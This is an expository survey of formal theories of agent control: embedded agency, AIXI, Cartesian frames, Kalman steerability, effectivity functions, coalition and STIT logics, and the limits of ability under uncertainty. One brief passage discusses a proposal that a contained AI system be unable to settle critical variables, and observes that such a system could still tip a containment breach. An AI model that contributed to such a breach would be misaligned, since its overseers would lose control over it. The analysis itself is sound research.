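# Formal models of agents inside their environments: what an agent can control and what is inevitable

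## The problem of an agent that is part of its world

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that chooses. It has a list of things the agent could do, a list of ways the rest of the world could be, and a rule that gives the outcome for each combination of the two. Economists, logicians, engineers and computer scientists use such models, mostly to work out what an agent ought to do. A more basic question is which outcomes the agent can bring about, which it can prevent, and which will happen whatever it does.

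The question is fairly easy when the agent is outside the world it acts on, as a chess player is outside the board. It is harder for an *embedded agent*, which is inside its environment and made of the same stuff. People, animals and robots are embedded agents. A person's decision is an event in a brain that obeys the same physics as the rest of the room, and a complete description of the room would already include the decision. It is then unclear what it means to say that the person could have done something else, or where the person ends and the room begins.

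### The agent outside its world

The usual way to avoid these difficulties is a *dualistic model*, in which agent and environment are separate from the start and exchange only inputs and outputs. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation (often with a numerical reward), and the cycle repeats. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), places the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and a person's muscles belong to the environment. The rule is sensible in practice, but applying it requires already knowing what the agent controls, so it cannot explain what control is.

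The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that Hutter described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He models agent and environment as two computing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for perceptions. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, which makes AIXI a more powerful kind of thing than any environment it considers. And because nothing crosses the line except through the two shared tapes, no event in the environment can damage AIXI or change how it computes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial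 Intelligence*, compare it to a person at a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. (Hutter's original paper does call AIXI "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but he means only that the two interact.)

### What changes when the agent is inside

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) base a complaint on the same comparison. Their character Alexei plays a video game and can poke its universe to see what happens, whereas Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and "is the universe poking itself". Demski and Garrabrant list four ways her situation differs from his and warn that these are entangled.

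Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. Arbital's entry *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples of how input channels fail. A psychedelic mushroom alters how the eater thinks as well as what the eater perceives, and an agent can drop an anvil on its own head. A model where the world can only send observations can't represent either event. Output channels fail too, because a world much larger than Emmy might contain a second robot that runs the same program, has had the same experiences, and so makes the same decisions. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether Emmy then controls one body or two depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

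Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete description of it in her head, because it would have to include a complete description of her head. Alexei, by contrast, can keep in mind every game he might be playing and rule out the ones that his observations contradict.

An embedded agent also has to reason about itself. Suppose a cartographer wants to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate, because the map affects the route it describes. An agent's beliefs about its own behaviour can be impossible to get right for the same reason. They can also lead it to choose badly. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons by proof about its own program takes five dollars when it could have had ten.

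Finally, Emmy is made of parts, while Alexei can treat himself as indivisible. She can change her parts, perhaps for the worse, and some of them may come to pursue aims that conflict with hers.

Defenders of AIXI accept most of this but dispute how much it matters. Wyeth's *responses to all criticisms of aixi* agrees that AIXI is dualist and that the model doesn't help with self-improvement, but expects some small modification to fix the remaining problems. It argues loosely that humans got by for thousands of years while believing themselves separate from the material world, and that evolution seems to have dealt with the anvil problem through pain.

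Both sides are more confident than the mathematical evidence warrants. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair to AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence, as though the same laws generated both. They tested it in about the simplest possible environment, where each observation repeats the latest action. The predictor fails badly on some sequence of actions, assigning the true run of observations a probability that shrinks to zero. However, no program can generate that sequence, the proof assumes that an adversary picks it, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the repaired agent would ever produce such a sequence by itself. A rescaled version of the same predictor does learn any deterministic computable environment. So the case against AIXI as a theory of embedded agents rests, for now, far more on what the model leaves out than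 on any proof that its repaired versions fail.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious repair. Its agent forms hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own way of behaving, and treats its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Standard dualistic agents betray each other in this game, but two identical agents of the new kind have reason to cooperate, since each expects its twin to make the same choice it does. This gives Emmy a way to act when she has a copy, but it doesn't settle whether she *controls* the copy, because learning about what another robot will do is not obviously the same as having power over it.

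### Possible worlds, and a lamp with two switches

Most of that work concerns what an embedded agent should believe and choose. What the agent can bring about is a separate question that needs far less formalism to state. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, suggests giving up "output" as a basic notion. A dualistic model has to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words that come out. Garrabrant instead asks which facts about the world the agent can force to be true or false, and the mouth movement and the words can both be such facts.

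A *possible world* is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. A *property* is a set of possible worlds, such as all those in which a certain lamp is on. An *option* is one way the agent can choose to be or act, and a whole policy, such as carrying an umbrella if and only if it rains, may count as one option. An *environment state* is one way everything outside the agent can be, including the choices of other agents. Each pair of an option and an environment state determines exactly one possible world. Decision theorists commonly draw this as a matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each environment state. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from this matrix.

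Write $a \cdot e$ for the world that results from option $a$ in environment state $e$. A property $S$ is then

- *ensurable* if some option makes it true in every environment state, that is, if there is an $a$ such that $a \cdot e$ lies in $S$ for every $e$;
- *preventable* if some option makes it false in every environment state, that is, if there is an $a$ such that $a \cdot e$ lies outside $S$ for every $e$;
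- *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable;
- *inevitable* if it holds for every combination, that is, if $a \cdot e$ lies in $S$ for every $a$ and every $e$.

Ensuring is a demanding standard because the chosen option has to work even in the least helpful environment state, and even if the agent has no idea which state the environment is in.

In the next example, a lamp depends on two switches. The agent sets switch $a$, and something else, such as a timer or a flatmate, sets switch $e$. The agent cannot see $e$ before setting $a$, so it has two options, up and down. A possible world here records the position of both switches and whether the lamp is on. What the agent can do about the property "lamp on" depends entirely on the wiring. The table below shows six wirings, and each entry in the second and third columns gives the lamp's state first with $e$ down and then with $e$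 up.

| The lamp is on when | Agent sets *a* down | Agent sets *a* up | Ensurable | Preventable | When *a* makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is up (*a* alone) | off, off | on, on | yes | yes | always |
| both are up (*a* AND *e*) | off, off | off, on | no | yes | when *e* is up |
| at least one is up (*a* OR *e*) | off, on | on, on | yes | no | when *e* is down |
| exactly one is up (*a* XOR *e*) | off, on | on, off | no | no | always |
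| *e* is up (*e* alone) | off, on | off, on | no | no | never |
| in every case (always on) | on, on | on, on | yes | no | never |

"Lamp on" is ensurable if one of the agent's two settings gives "on, on", and preventable if one of them gives "off, off". It is controllable, meaning both ensurable and preventable, only when the lamp is wired to $a$ alone. With the AND wiring, the agent can keep the lamp off but can turn it on only if $e$ is also on. With OR, it can guarantee that the lamp is on but not that it is off. The XOR lamp works like a staircase light with a switch on each floor. Flipping $a$ always changes the lamp, but the agent can neither ensure nor prevent "lamp on", because the result of either setting depends on the position of $e$.

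These six cases cover nearly everything two such switches can do. Most of the sixteen possible wirings differ from those in the table only in which position counts as "up", and the only real omission is a lamp that never lights.

Some different lamps have the same entries in the columns for ensuring and preventing. For both the OR lamp and the lamp that is always on, light is ensurable and not preventable. The agent's switch sometimes determines whether the OR lamp is lit. The agent "ensures" light from the other lamp only in the trivial sense that every option, including doing nothing, has the same result. Any inevitable property is ensurable for an agent that has at least one option, so ensurability is no evidence that the agent contributes anything. Checking for inevitability distinguishes the two lamps, because light is inevitable only for the lamp that is always on.

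The tests do not separate XOR from $e$ alone. In both wirings, "lamp on" is neither ensurable nor preventable, and it is not inevitable. But the agent's choice always changes the result with XOR and never does with $e$ alone. The tests miss this difference because they require one option that works in every environment state, whereas the switch matters if two options give different results in even one state. If a property is controllable, the agent's choice makes a difference to it. Every other combination of verdicts leaves open whether the choice matters. For example, a seventh lamp that never lights would have the same two verdicts as the AND lamp.

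All these verdicts also depend on the list of options. An agent with a screwdriver could rewire the lamp, and once the list includes that option, the light that was always on may no longer be inevitable.

### Four views of control and two disputes

Researchers have understood control in four main ways. In game theory and the logic of ability, an agent controls an outcome if it can guarantee that outcome whatever the environment does. Cartesian frames keep this definition but treat the split between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide up the same possible worlds. Other researchers measure control as an amount of influence, for instance in bits. A fourth approach starts with the world's dynamics and looks for the agent as a pattern in them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), for example, models the environment as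 a computation that also simulates the agent. Wyeth and Hutter report that in Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

These views disagree about whether a theory may assume from the start that the agent chooses freely among its options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* openly makes this assumption its most fundamental building block. But Emmy's choice is one more fact about her world, and she will make only one in the end. The views also disagree about whether the boundary around an agent is a fact or a convention. If the agent itself set the timer yesterday, it is not obvious that the timer's switch belongs to the environment today. The choice of boundary can also have mathematical consequences. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that moving a pre-processing step from the environment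 into the agent can change a reinforcement learning problem's value functions, the standard measure of how good a situation is, even though the problem itself stays the same.

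## Control as a guarantee: control theory, games and logics of ability

In the oldest of the four views of control, having power over an outcome means having an option that secures it whatever everyone else does. A shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes has this power over the passing of an ordinary resolution. A shareholder with 10 per cent does not, even if they are on the winning side every year, because they win only when enough of the others happen to agree.

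Treating control as a guarantee requires no probabilities and no theory of what other agents want. A guarantee that holds against a determined opponent also holds against a careless one, and against natural events such as the weather. Guarantees also never conflict. If one shareholder can ensure that a resolution passes, no other shareholder can ensure that it fails. A guarantee is always relative to a list of environment states, so a standard that seems too strict can be relaxed by shortening the list. For example, a power cut can defeat any light switch, but leaving power cuts off the list limits the question to what the switch can do while the power is on.

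### Steering when nobody else chooses

Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer machines and processes, starts from the case in which nobody else makes a choice. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman asked when an input can drive a system from any state to any other. He considered systems of the form

$$x' = Ax + Bu,$$

where $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers describing the system's state, $x'$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the input that the agent chooses at each instant. The matrix $A$ gives the system's own motion and $B$ gives the effect of the input. Engineers call the system "controllable" if the agent can take it from every state to every other. *Steerable* is a safer word, because this is a different idea from being both ensurable and preventable.

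Kalman's test is whether the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, meaning that its columns point in $n$ independent directions. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. The system's own motion turns a push along $B$ into a movement along $AB$, then along $A^2B$, and so on. The list can stop at $A^{n-1}B$ because higher powers of $A$ are combinations of the lower ones and add no new direction.

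Take a cart on a frictionless track, with position $p$ and velocity $v$, and let the agent choose its acceleration $u$. Then $p' = v$ and $v' = u$, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B$ and $AB$ are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is steerable. The input directly changes only the velocity, but the velocity then changes the position. For example, to move from rest at 0 metres to rest at 1 metre in two seconds, the agent accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for one second and brakes equally hard for the next.

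A boat whose engine adds a speed $u$ to a steady current $v$ instead obeys $p' = v + u$ and $v' = 0$. The matrix $A$ is the same, but now $B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$, so $AB = 0$ and the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix}$ has rank only 1. The agent can put the boat anywhere along the river, but the current keeps its original speed under every input, so that speed is inevitable given the starting conditions.

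Kalman's equation does not include anyone else's choices. From a given starting state, each input leads to exactly one future, as if the matrix of options and environment states had a single column. The agent can therefore ensure any property that some option makes true.

Now suppose that wind also pushes the cart, so that $v' = u + w$, where $w$ can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. If the agent has to fix its whole sequence of accelerations in advance, the best it can guarantee is that the two-second trip ends within 0.2 metres of the target. If it can measure the wind at every instant, it can subtract the wind from the planned acceleration and again ensure that the cart stops exactly on the mark. The guarantee now depends on whether the agent must commit before it sees the wind, which makes steering a game. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such *differential games* in the 1950s and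 1960s, largely to analyse pursuit and evasion.

### What each group can force

One way to describe power among several players is to list what each group, or *coalition*, can force. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied such lists in 1982 as *effectivity functions*. The underlying model is a *game form*, which is a game without the players' preferences. It consists of a set $N$ of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that gives the outcome for every combination of strategies. A set of outcomes $X$ is on the list $E(C)$ for a coalition $C$ if the members of $C$ have a joint strategy that puts the outcome in $X$ whatever the other players do. If the two players are the agent and its environment, a property is ensurable when it is on the agent's list, and preventable when its negation is on that list.

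*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) illustrates the idea with two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Either person can rule out a joint evening at one concert by going to the other. Neither can ensure alone that they meet or that they miss each other, but together they can force any outcome.

This definition requires the group to pick a strategy that works against every reply. Game theorists call it *α-effectivity*. A weaker notion, *β-effectivity*, only requires the group to have some answer to each thing the others might do. For an agent with options $a$, facing environment states $e$, the two notions differ in the order of the quantifiers:

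$$\alpha:\ \exists a\ \forall e\ (a \cdot e \in S) \qquad\qquad \beta:\ \forall e\ \exists a\ (a \cdot e \in S)$$

The XOR lamp, which is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up, shows the difference between α-power and β-power. The agent cannot ensure that the lamp is lit, so it has no α-power to light it. But it can put its switch up if the other is down, and down if the other is up, so it has β-power to have the lamp on. By the same reasoning, it has β-power to have the lamp off. When the lamp depends on $e$ alone, the agent has neither β-power. So β-effectivity distinguishes these two lamps, which the tests for ensuring and preventing do not.

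Opponents can both have β-power over the same thing. A flatmate who sets the other switch also has an answer to each position of the agent's switch, and so has β-power over both light and darkness. If the agent wants light and the flatmate wants darkness, only one of them will get what they want. In general, a group has β-power for $X$ exactly when the players outside it have no α-power to prevent $X$. This is weaker than being able to secure $X$.

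An agent that sees the other player's move before choosing can turn β-power into α-power. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, model such an agent by making each of the second player's strategies a function from the first player's choices to the second player's moves. In the XOR lamp, the second player has four such strategies: always up, always down, copy the other switch, and do the opposite. Doing the opposite always lights the lamp and copying always keeps it dark, so an agent that can see the other switch controls the lamp completely, even though the wiring is the same.

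### The laws of coalition logic

Marc Pauly's *coalition logic* (2002) is a formal language for reasoning about α-power. The formula $[C]\varphi$ means that coalition $C$ can force $\varphi$ to be true. Pauly proposed five conditions on effectivity functions, where $S$ is now the set of all outcomes:

- *Liveness*: no coalition can force the empty set, since some outcome has to occur.
- *Safety*: every coalition can force $S$.
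- *Outcome monotonicity*: a coalition that can force $X$ can force every larger set that includes $X$.
- *Superadditivity*: if $C$ can force $X$, $D$ can force $Y$, and $C$ and $D$ have no members in common, then $C$ and $D$ together can force $X \cap Y$, the set of outcomes in both $X$ and $Y$.
- *N-maximality*: if the empty coalition cannot force the complement of $X$, then all the players together can force $X$.

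The main principle is superadditivity. If one person can ensure that the door is shut and another can ensure that the light is on, together they can ensure both, because each person's strategy works whatever the other does. The groups being combined must not overlap, because an agent that can ensure that the light is on, and can also ensure that it is off, cannot ensure both at once.

Superadditivity also explains why guarantees never conflict. If $C$ could force $X$ and the remaining players could force its opposite, everyone together could force an outcome with both properties, which liveness rules out. β-powers can conflict, as in the example of the agent and the flatmate. By superadditivity, a group also never loses power by gaining members, because the new members don't have to force anything in particular.

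N-maximality means that the players' choices together determine the outcome. A model of a game with dice must therefore include an extra player, often called "nature", who chooses how the dice land.

The sets of outcomes that the empty coalition can force are the inevitable ones. A group with no members has exactly one joint strategy, which is to do nothing, and every player is outside the group. So it can force $X$ only if the outcome falls in $X$ whatever all the players do. With one agent and one environment, this is what it means for $X$ to be inevitable. If $Z$ is the set of outcomes that can occur, the empty coalition of any game can force $Z$, every set that includes $Z$, and nothing else.

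### An error about inevitability

Every game form gives an effectivity function that satisfies Pauly's conditions, and he called such functions *playable*. Pauly also claimed the converse, that every playable effectivity function comes from some game form, but Goranko and colleagues found that this fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Logicians had used Pauly's representation theorem, which combines both claims, to switch freely between game forms and effectivity functions.

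Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force the outcome into any infinite set of numbers. The empty coalition can force it into any *cofinite* set, one that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These powers satisfy all five of Pauly's conditions. Superadditivity holds, for instance, because an infinite set is still infinite after losing finitely many members. But the set of all numbers except 7 is cofinite, so it is inevitable that the outcome will not be 7, and the same is true of every other number. No game can give these powers, because every play of a game must produce one of the outcomes.

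Goranko and colleagues generalise the example using *filters*. A filter is a family of sets that contains the whole space, the intersection of any two of its members and every superset of a member, but not the empty set. A list of inevitable properties ought to obey these rules. A filter is *principal* if it consists of all the supersets of one particular set. Any non-principal filter yields a counterexample.

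The most extreme counterexamples come from non-principal *ultrafilters*, which contain either $X$ or its complement for every set $X$. (Proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice.) Every yes-or-no question about the outcome then has an inevitable answer, and the player can force only what is inevitable anyway. For example, the number is inevitably even or inevitably odd. Yet for each particular number, it is inevitable that the outcome is not that number.

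Pauly's proof fails for the empty coalition. He builds a game in which the members of a coalition can keep the outcome inside the set $X$ they want by all naming $X$. The empty coalition has no members to name a set, so nothing keeps the outcome inside the sets that are supposed to be inevitable.

The repair is to require that the empty coalition's list has a smallest set, which is the set of outcomes that can actually occur. Goranko and colleagues call playable functions that meet this condition *truly playable* and prove that these functions correspond exactly to game forms. Equivalently, whenever all the players together can force $X$, they can force some single outcome in $X$. When there are finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable. The axioms of coalition logic therefore stay the same, because any formula that is true somewhere in a playable model is also true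 somewhere in a finite one.

Another repair adds a player, the "decider", who picks an outcome from the set the others leave open. Every nonempty coalition of the original players keeps exactly the powers it had, but the empty coalition can now force only the set of all outcomes. Before the repair, it was inevitable that the outcome would not be 7, but now the decider can choose 7. So what the original players can force, alone or together, does not determine what is inevitable, and a model must also specify which outcomes are possible.

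### What a list of guarantees leaves out

Different finite games can also have identical lists of α-powers. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two robots that control a warehouse gate. Robot $a$ can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot $b$, which can choose "open" or "close". In a second version of the game, delegation is broken and the gate closes whenever $a$ delegates. Every coalition has the same α-powers in both versions. Robot $a$ can force the gate open or force it closed, while $b$ alone can force only that the gate is either open or closed.

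To tell the versions apart, Chen and colleagues use *actual powers*. An actual power is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible after a coalition has acted, so larger sets that contain it don't automatically count. When delegation works, $a$ has an action that leaves both outcomes possible, but when it is broken, every action of $a$ fixes the outcome. The versions differ only in what $a$ can leave to $b$. They give $b$ the same powers, actual or otherwise, even though $b$ is the robot that sometimes gets to decide.

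For two players, Chen and colleagues give conditions that characterise actual powers exactly, as the corrected theorem does for α-powers. The obvious generalisation fails with three players because the conditions do not capture how partly overlapping coalitions must fit together.

Their conditions also cover games that drop some assumptions of the standard model. Players may have no available action, as when a game of rock-paper-scissors is over. Some combinations of individual actions may be impossible, as when two people are in a room with one chair and either can sit down but not both. The players' actions may also leave the outcome open, as when someone tilts a table and the vase on it may or may not fall. The chair example is awkward for any model that assumes every option can occur with every environment state, because each person can sit down only if the other stays standing.

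### Guarantees over time

Most outcomes take more than one move to bring about, so *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, deals with strategies. At each state of a system, every player picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state. A strategy specifies a player's action for every possible history of play. The formula $\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle \varphi$ means that the players in $C$ have strategies that make $\varphi$ true whatever the others do. Here $\varphi$ can be a claim about the whole future, such as "the lamp is always on" or "the lamp is on at some point". Coalition logic is the part of ATL that concerns only the next state.

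An agent can often ensure over time what it cannot ensure in a single step. For example, it cannot move the cart a metre in an instant, but it can in two seconds. A coalition can keep $\varphi$ true for ever exactly when $\varphi$ is true now and the coalition can ensure that the next state is one from which it can still keep $\varphi$ true for ever. Goranko and Jamroga extended effectivity functions to abilities over time, with infinite paths as outcomes instead of single states.

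More time does not always help. Suppose that the agent and the flatmate each reset their switch on the XOR lamp every evening, at the same moment. No strategy guarantees that the lamp will ever be lit, because the flatmate might match the agent's position every evening for ever. But suppose that the agent sets its switch by tossing a fair coin each evening, and the flatmate cannot predict the result. Then the chance that the lamp has still not been lit after $n$ evenings is $1/2^n$, less than one in a thousand after ten. Most people would say that this agent can get the lamp lit, but the strict guarantee view implies that it cannot, which is a serious objection to the view. Some later logics address this objection by letting agents guarantee probabilities.

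While ATL describes what players could do, *STIT* logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what they are doing. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988, and John Horty and others developed it further. In this logic the past is fixed and the future branches, so moments form a tree. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and many histories can run through the same moment. An agent's choice at a moment narrows these to a smaller set, which usually still contains more than one history.

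A property is *settled* at a moment if it holds on every history through that moment. An agent sees to it that $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds on every history that its choice leaves open. The agent *deliberatively* sees to it that $\varphi$ if, in addition, $\varphi$ is not settled at the moment of choice.

Settledness is inevitability at a particular time. Whether the lamp is on at noon may be open at eight o'clock and settled by eleven. Once settled, it stays settled, because every history that runs through a later moment also runs through the earlier ones.

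The deliberative condition excludes the lamp that is always on. Every choice the agent makes leaves only histories in which this lamp is lit, so in the plain sense the agent sees to it that the lamp is lit. But the agent does not deliberatively see to it, because it was already settled that the lamp would be lit. An agent that puts its switch up does deliberatively see to it that the OR lamp is lit, even if the other switch is up too. When the XOR lamp is lit, neither agent has seen to it individually, but the two have together.

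### Ability is not ordinary possibility

In standard modal logic, "possibly $p$" means that $p$ is true in at least one accessible possible world. If the actual world counts as accessible, whatever is true is possible. And if "$p$ or $q$" is possible, then $p$ is possible or $q$ is possible. In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that neither law holds for ability.

Kenny's best-known case is a pack of cards lying face down. A person who can draw a card can draw one that is red or black, since every card is one or the other. But the person has neither the ability to draw a red card nor the ability to draw a black one. The first law fails for a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once by luck, because that one hit does not show an ability to hit it.

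α-effectivity handles both cases. In the card case, each option is a position in the pack, and each environment state is an order of the cards. Every option gives "red or black" in every order, but none gives red in every order. In terms of quantifiers, possibility has one ("there is a world") and ability has two ("there is an option such that, in every environment state"). Mark Brown proposed a logic of ability with this two-quantifier structure in 1988.

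Coalition logic contains ordinary necessity and possibility as extreme cases. What the empty coalition can force happens whatever anyone does, so it is necessary. For the coalition of all players, ability behaves like possibility. If they can force "$p$ or $q$" but cannot force $p$, then not-$p$ is inevitable by N-maximality, and so they can force $q$ by superadditivity. Kenny's distinction applies to coalitions that include some players but not all.

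### Four kinds of power

There are four cases, depending on whether an agent can ensure $\varphi$ and whether it can ensure $\neg\varphi$. Wang (2026) names the four cases and studies them systematically in *Beyond Ability*. They match the earlier conclusions about the lamps.

| Category | Can ensure φ | Can ensure not-φ | Example | "Lamp on" when the wiring is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | a dictator who decides the issue either way | *a* alone |
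| Positive determination | yes | no | a monitor who can trigger a shutdown that others can also trigger | OR, always on |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | a board member with a veto | AND |
| Full inability | no | no | one player in matching pennies | XOR, *e* alone |

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the outcome depends on whether the coins match. The game has the same structure as the XOR lamp.

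Wang focuses mainly on full inability, because earlier work defined inability as not being able to force $\varphi$. That definition puts the board member with a veto in the same category as a voter who can neither pass the motion nor block it. If a coalition has full control over an issue, superadditivity and liveness imply that the players outside it have full inability. The converse fails, since both players in matching pennies have full inability. It holds only if we also assume *α-duality*, which says that a coalition can force $X$ whenever the others cannot prevent it. This assumption makes α-power and β-power coincide. Under α-duality, switching from $\varphi$ to its negation exchanges positive and adverse determination, and switching from a coalition to everyone outside it exchanges full control and full inability.

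Each category is also *convex*. For example, if $X \subseteq Y \subseteq Z$ and an agent has full inability over both $X$ and $Z$, it also has full inability over $Y$. If it could ensure $Y$, it could ensure the larger set $Z$, and if it could prevent $Y$, it could prevent the smaller set $X$. An engineer who finds that a narrow and a broad version of a requirement fall in the same category therefore needn't check the versions in between.

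If a coalition has full inability over an issue, all its subgroups do also. Wang can therefore measure an issue's protection against collusion by the size of the smallest coalition that can settle it in at least one direction. In matching pennies, this size is two.

The accompanying logic keeps the axioms of coalition logic and adds one that defines a new operator for full inability: a coalition has full inability over $\varphi$ if and only if it can force neither $\varphi$ nor not-$\varphi$.

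Wang proves that the resulting system is sound and complete. Checking whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, as in coalition logic, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. Because the new axiom is a definition, the new language can't express anything the old one couldn't, as Wang acknowledges. Wang also restates Pauly's representation theorem in its uncorrected form. This does not affect the results, because the proofs start from either the playability conditions or an actual game.

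Wang's conclusions from full inability are more doubtful. Wang suggests that a coalition with full inability is "strategically irrelevant" to the issue, and that full inability might be enough to free it from responsibility. The XOR lamp is a counterexample. Someone who flips a staircase switch while nobody touches the other one has turned the light off, and it would be strange to excuse them because a flatmate could have flipped the other switch at the same moment. Wang makes a similar point about matching pennies, where each player matters once the two coordinate.

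The same weakness affects the paper's proposal to require that a contained AI system have full inability, meaning that it cannot settle critical variables in either direction. Such a system might still make the difference between a breach and no breach, depending on what everything else was doing.

### Knowing which option works

Suppose a person faces a safe with a four-digit combination that they don't know. They can dial any of the 10,000 combinations, so one of their options opens the safe, but it would be odd to say that they can open it.

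Whether the guarantee view gives the wrong answer depends on the model. If the combination is part of the environment state, each option opens the safe in just one of 10,000 environment states, so the agent cannot ensure that it opens. Some option works for each combination, but no single option works for all of them, so the agent has β-power without α-power, as with the XOR lamp. The guarantee view gives the wrong answer when the model treats the combination as a fixed fact about the situation, as ATL models often do because the safe's setting is part of the system's current state. One option is then certain to open the safe, so "the agent can open the safe" is true in standard ATL.

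Adding knowledge to the logic does not automatically fix this. Ågotnes and Alechina (2018), in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*, combine coalition logic with operators for individual and group knowledge, and prove that their axioms are complete. In their language, $K_i[\{i\}]\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows that $i$ can force $\varphi$. In the model with a fixed combination, this is true of the person at the safe, who knows that one of the combinations will work but not which one. Philosophers call the knowledge that some combination will work *de dicto*, and the knowledge of which one will work *de re*. Effectivity functions cannot express this difference, because they list the sets that a player can force, not the actions that force them.

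The usual reply is to count only *uniform strategies*, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. All 10,000 possible settings look the same to the person at the safe, so a uniform strategy must try the same combination first in all of them and cannot guarantee that the safe opens at the first attempt.

With enough time, the person may still be able to open the safe. Trying 0000, then 0001 and so on is a uniform strategy that always succeeds within 10,000 attempts, which take just under fourteen hours at five seconds each. But if the safe locks permanently after three wrong attempts, no uniform strategy guarantees success. Requiring a uniform strategy matches what people ordinarily mean by being able to open a safe, but it makes the logic much harder to compute with. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Laurențiu Țiplea proved in 2011 that no algorithm can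 decide in general whether an ATL formula is true in a given system when team members see different things and remember everything they have seen.

Defining ability by uniform strategies still overstates what agents can do when the necessary reasoning is too hard for them. Suppose that the safe has a 600-digit number engraved on its door, the product of two large primes, and that the combination is the smaller prime. The person can read the number and knows this rule. Only one combination is compatible with this information, so dialling it counts as a uniform strategy, and the person counts as able to open the safe. But finding the prime could take longer than a lifetime. The definition excludes only strategies that depend on facts the agent cannot observe, and this person can observe the relevant facts but has difficulty working out what follows from them. An embedded agent will often have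 the same difficulty, because it has to reason using a small part of the world it is reasoning about.

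## Cartesian frames: an agent as a way of dividing possible worlds

A game form begins with a list of players, and an effectivity function records what each group of players can force, so both take the players as given. Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames instead begins with a set of possible worlds and no players. An agent appears only when someone treats each world as the joint result of what the agent chose and what its environment did. The same worlds can be divided between agent and environment in many ways, and the theory gives none of them a special status.

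Each such division is a *Cartesian frame*. It is called Cartesian because the agent is formally separate from everything else, as mind is from matter in Descartes. The word "frame" indicates that this separation belongs to a way of looking at the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant keeps the dualistic model's split but treats it as an approximation with known limits. That post is the first of twelve published in October and November 2020, and his 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents part of the theory to philosophers.

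### A matrix of worlds

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A frame over $W$ is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is a set of options, $E$ is a set of environment states, and $\cdot$ is a function that assigns a world $a \cdot e$ in $W$ to each option $a$ and state $e$. If both sets are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with options as rows, environment states as columns, and worlds as entries.

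Garrabrant avoids calling the members of $A$ actions because an option might also be a private thought. The agent does not need input or output channels, and it does not have to be an object that lasts through time. A frame contains no probabilities or preferences because the theory is about what an agent could do, not what it will or should do.

The definitions of ensurable, preventable and controllable properties now become three sets:

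$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E\ \ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E\ \ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

In the matrix, $S$ is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside $S$, preventable if some row lies entirely outside it, and controllable if there is a row of each kind. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this fits well with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases.

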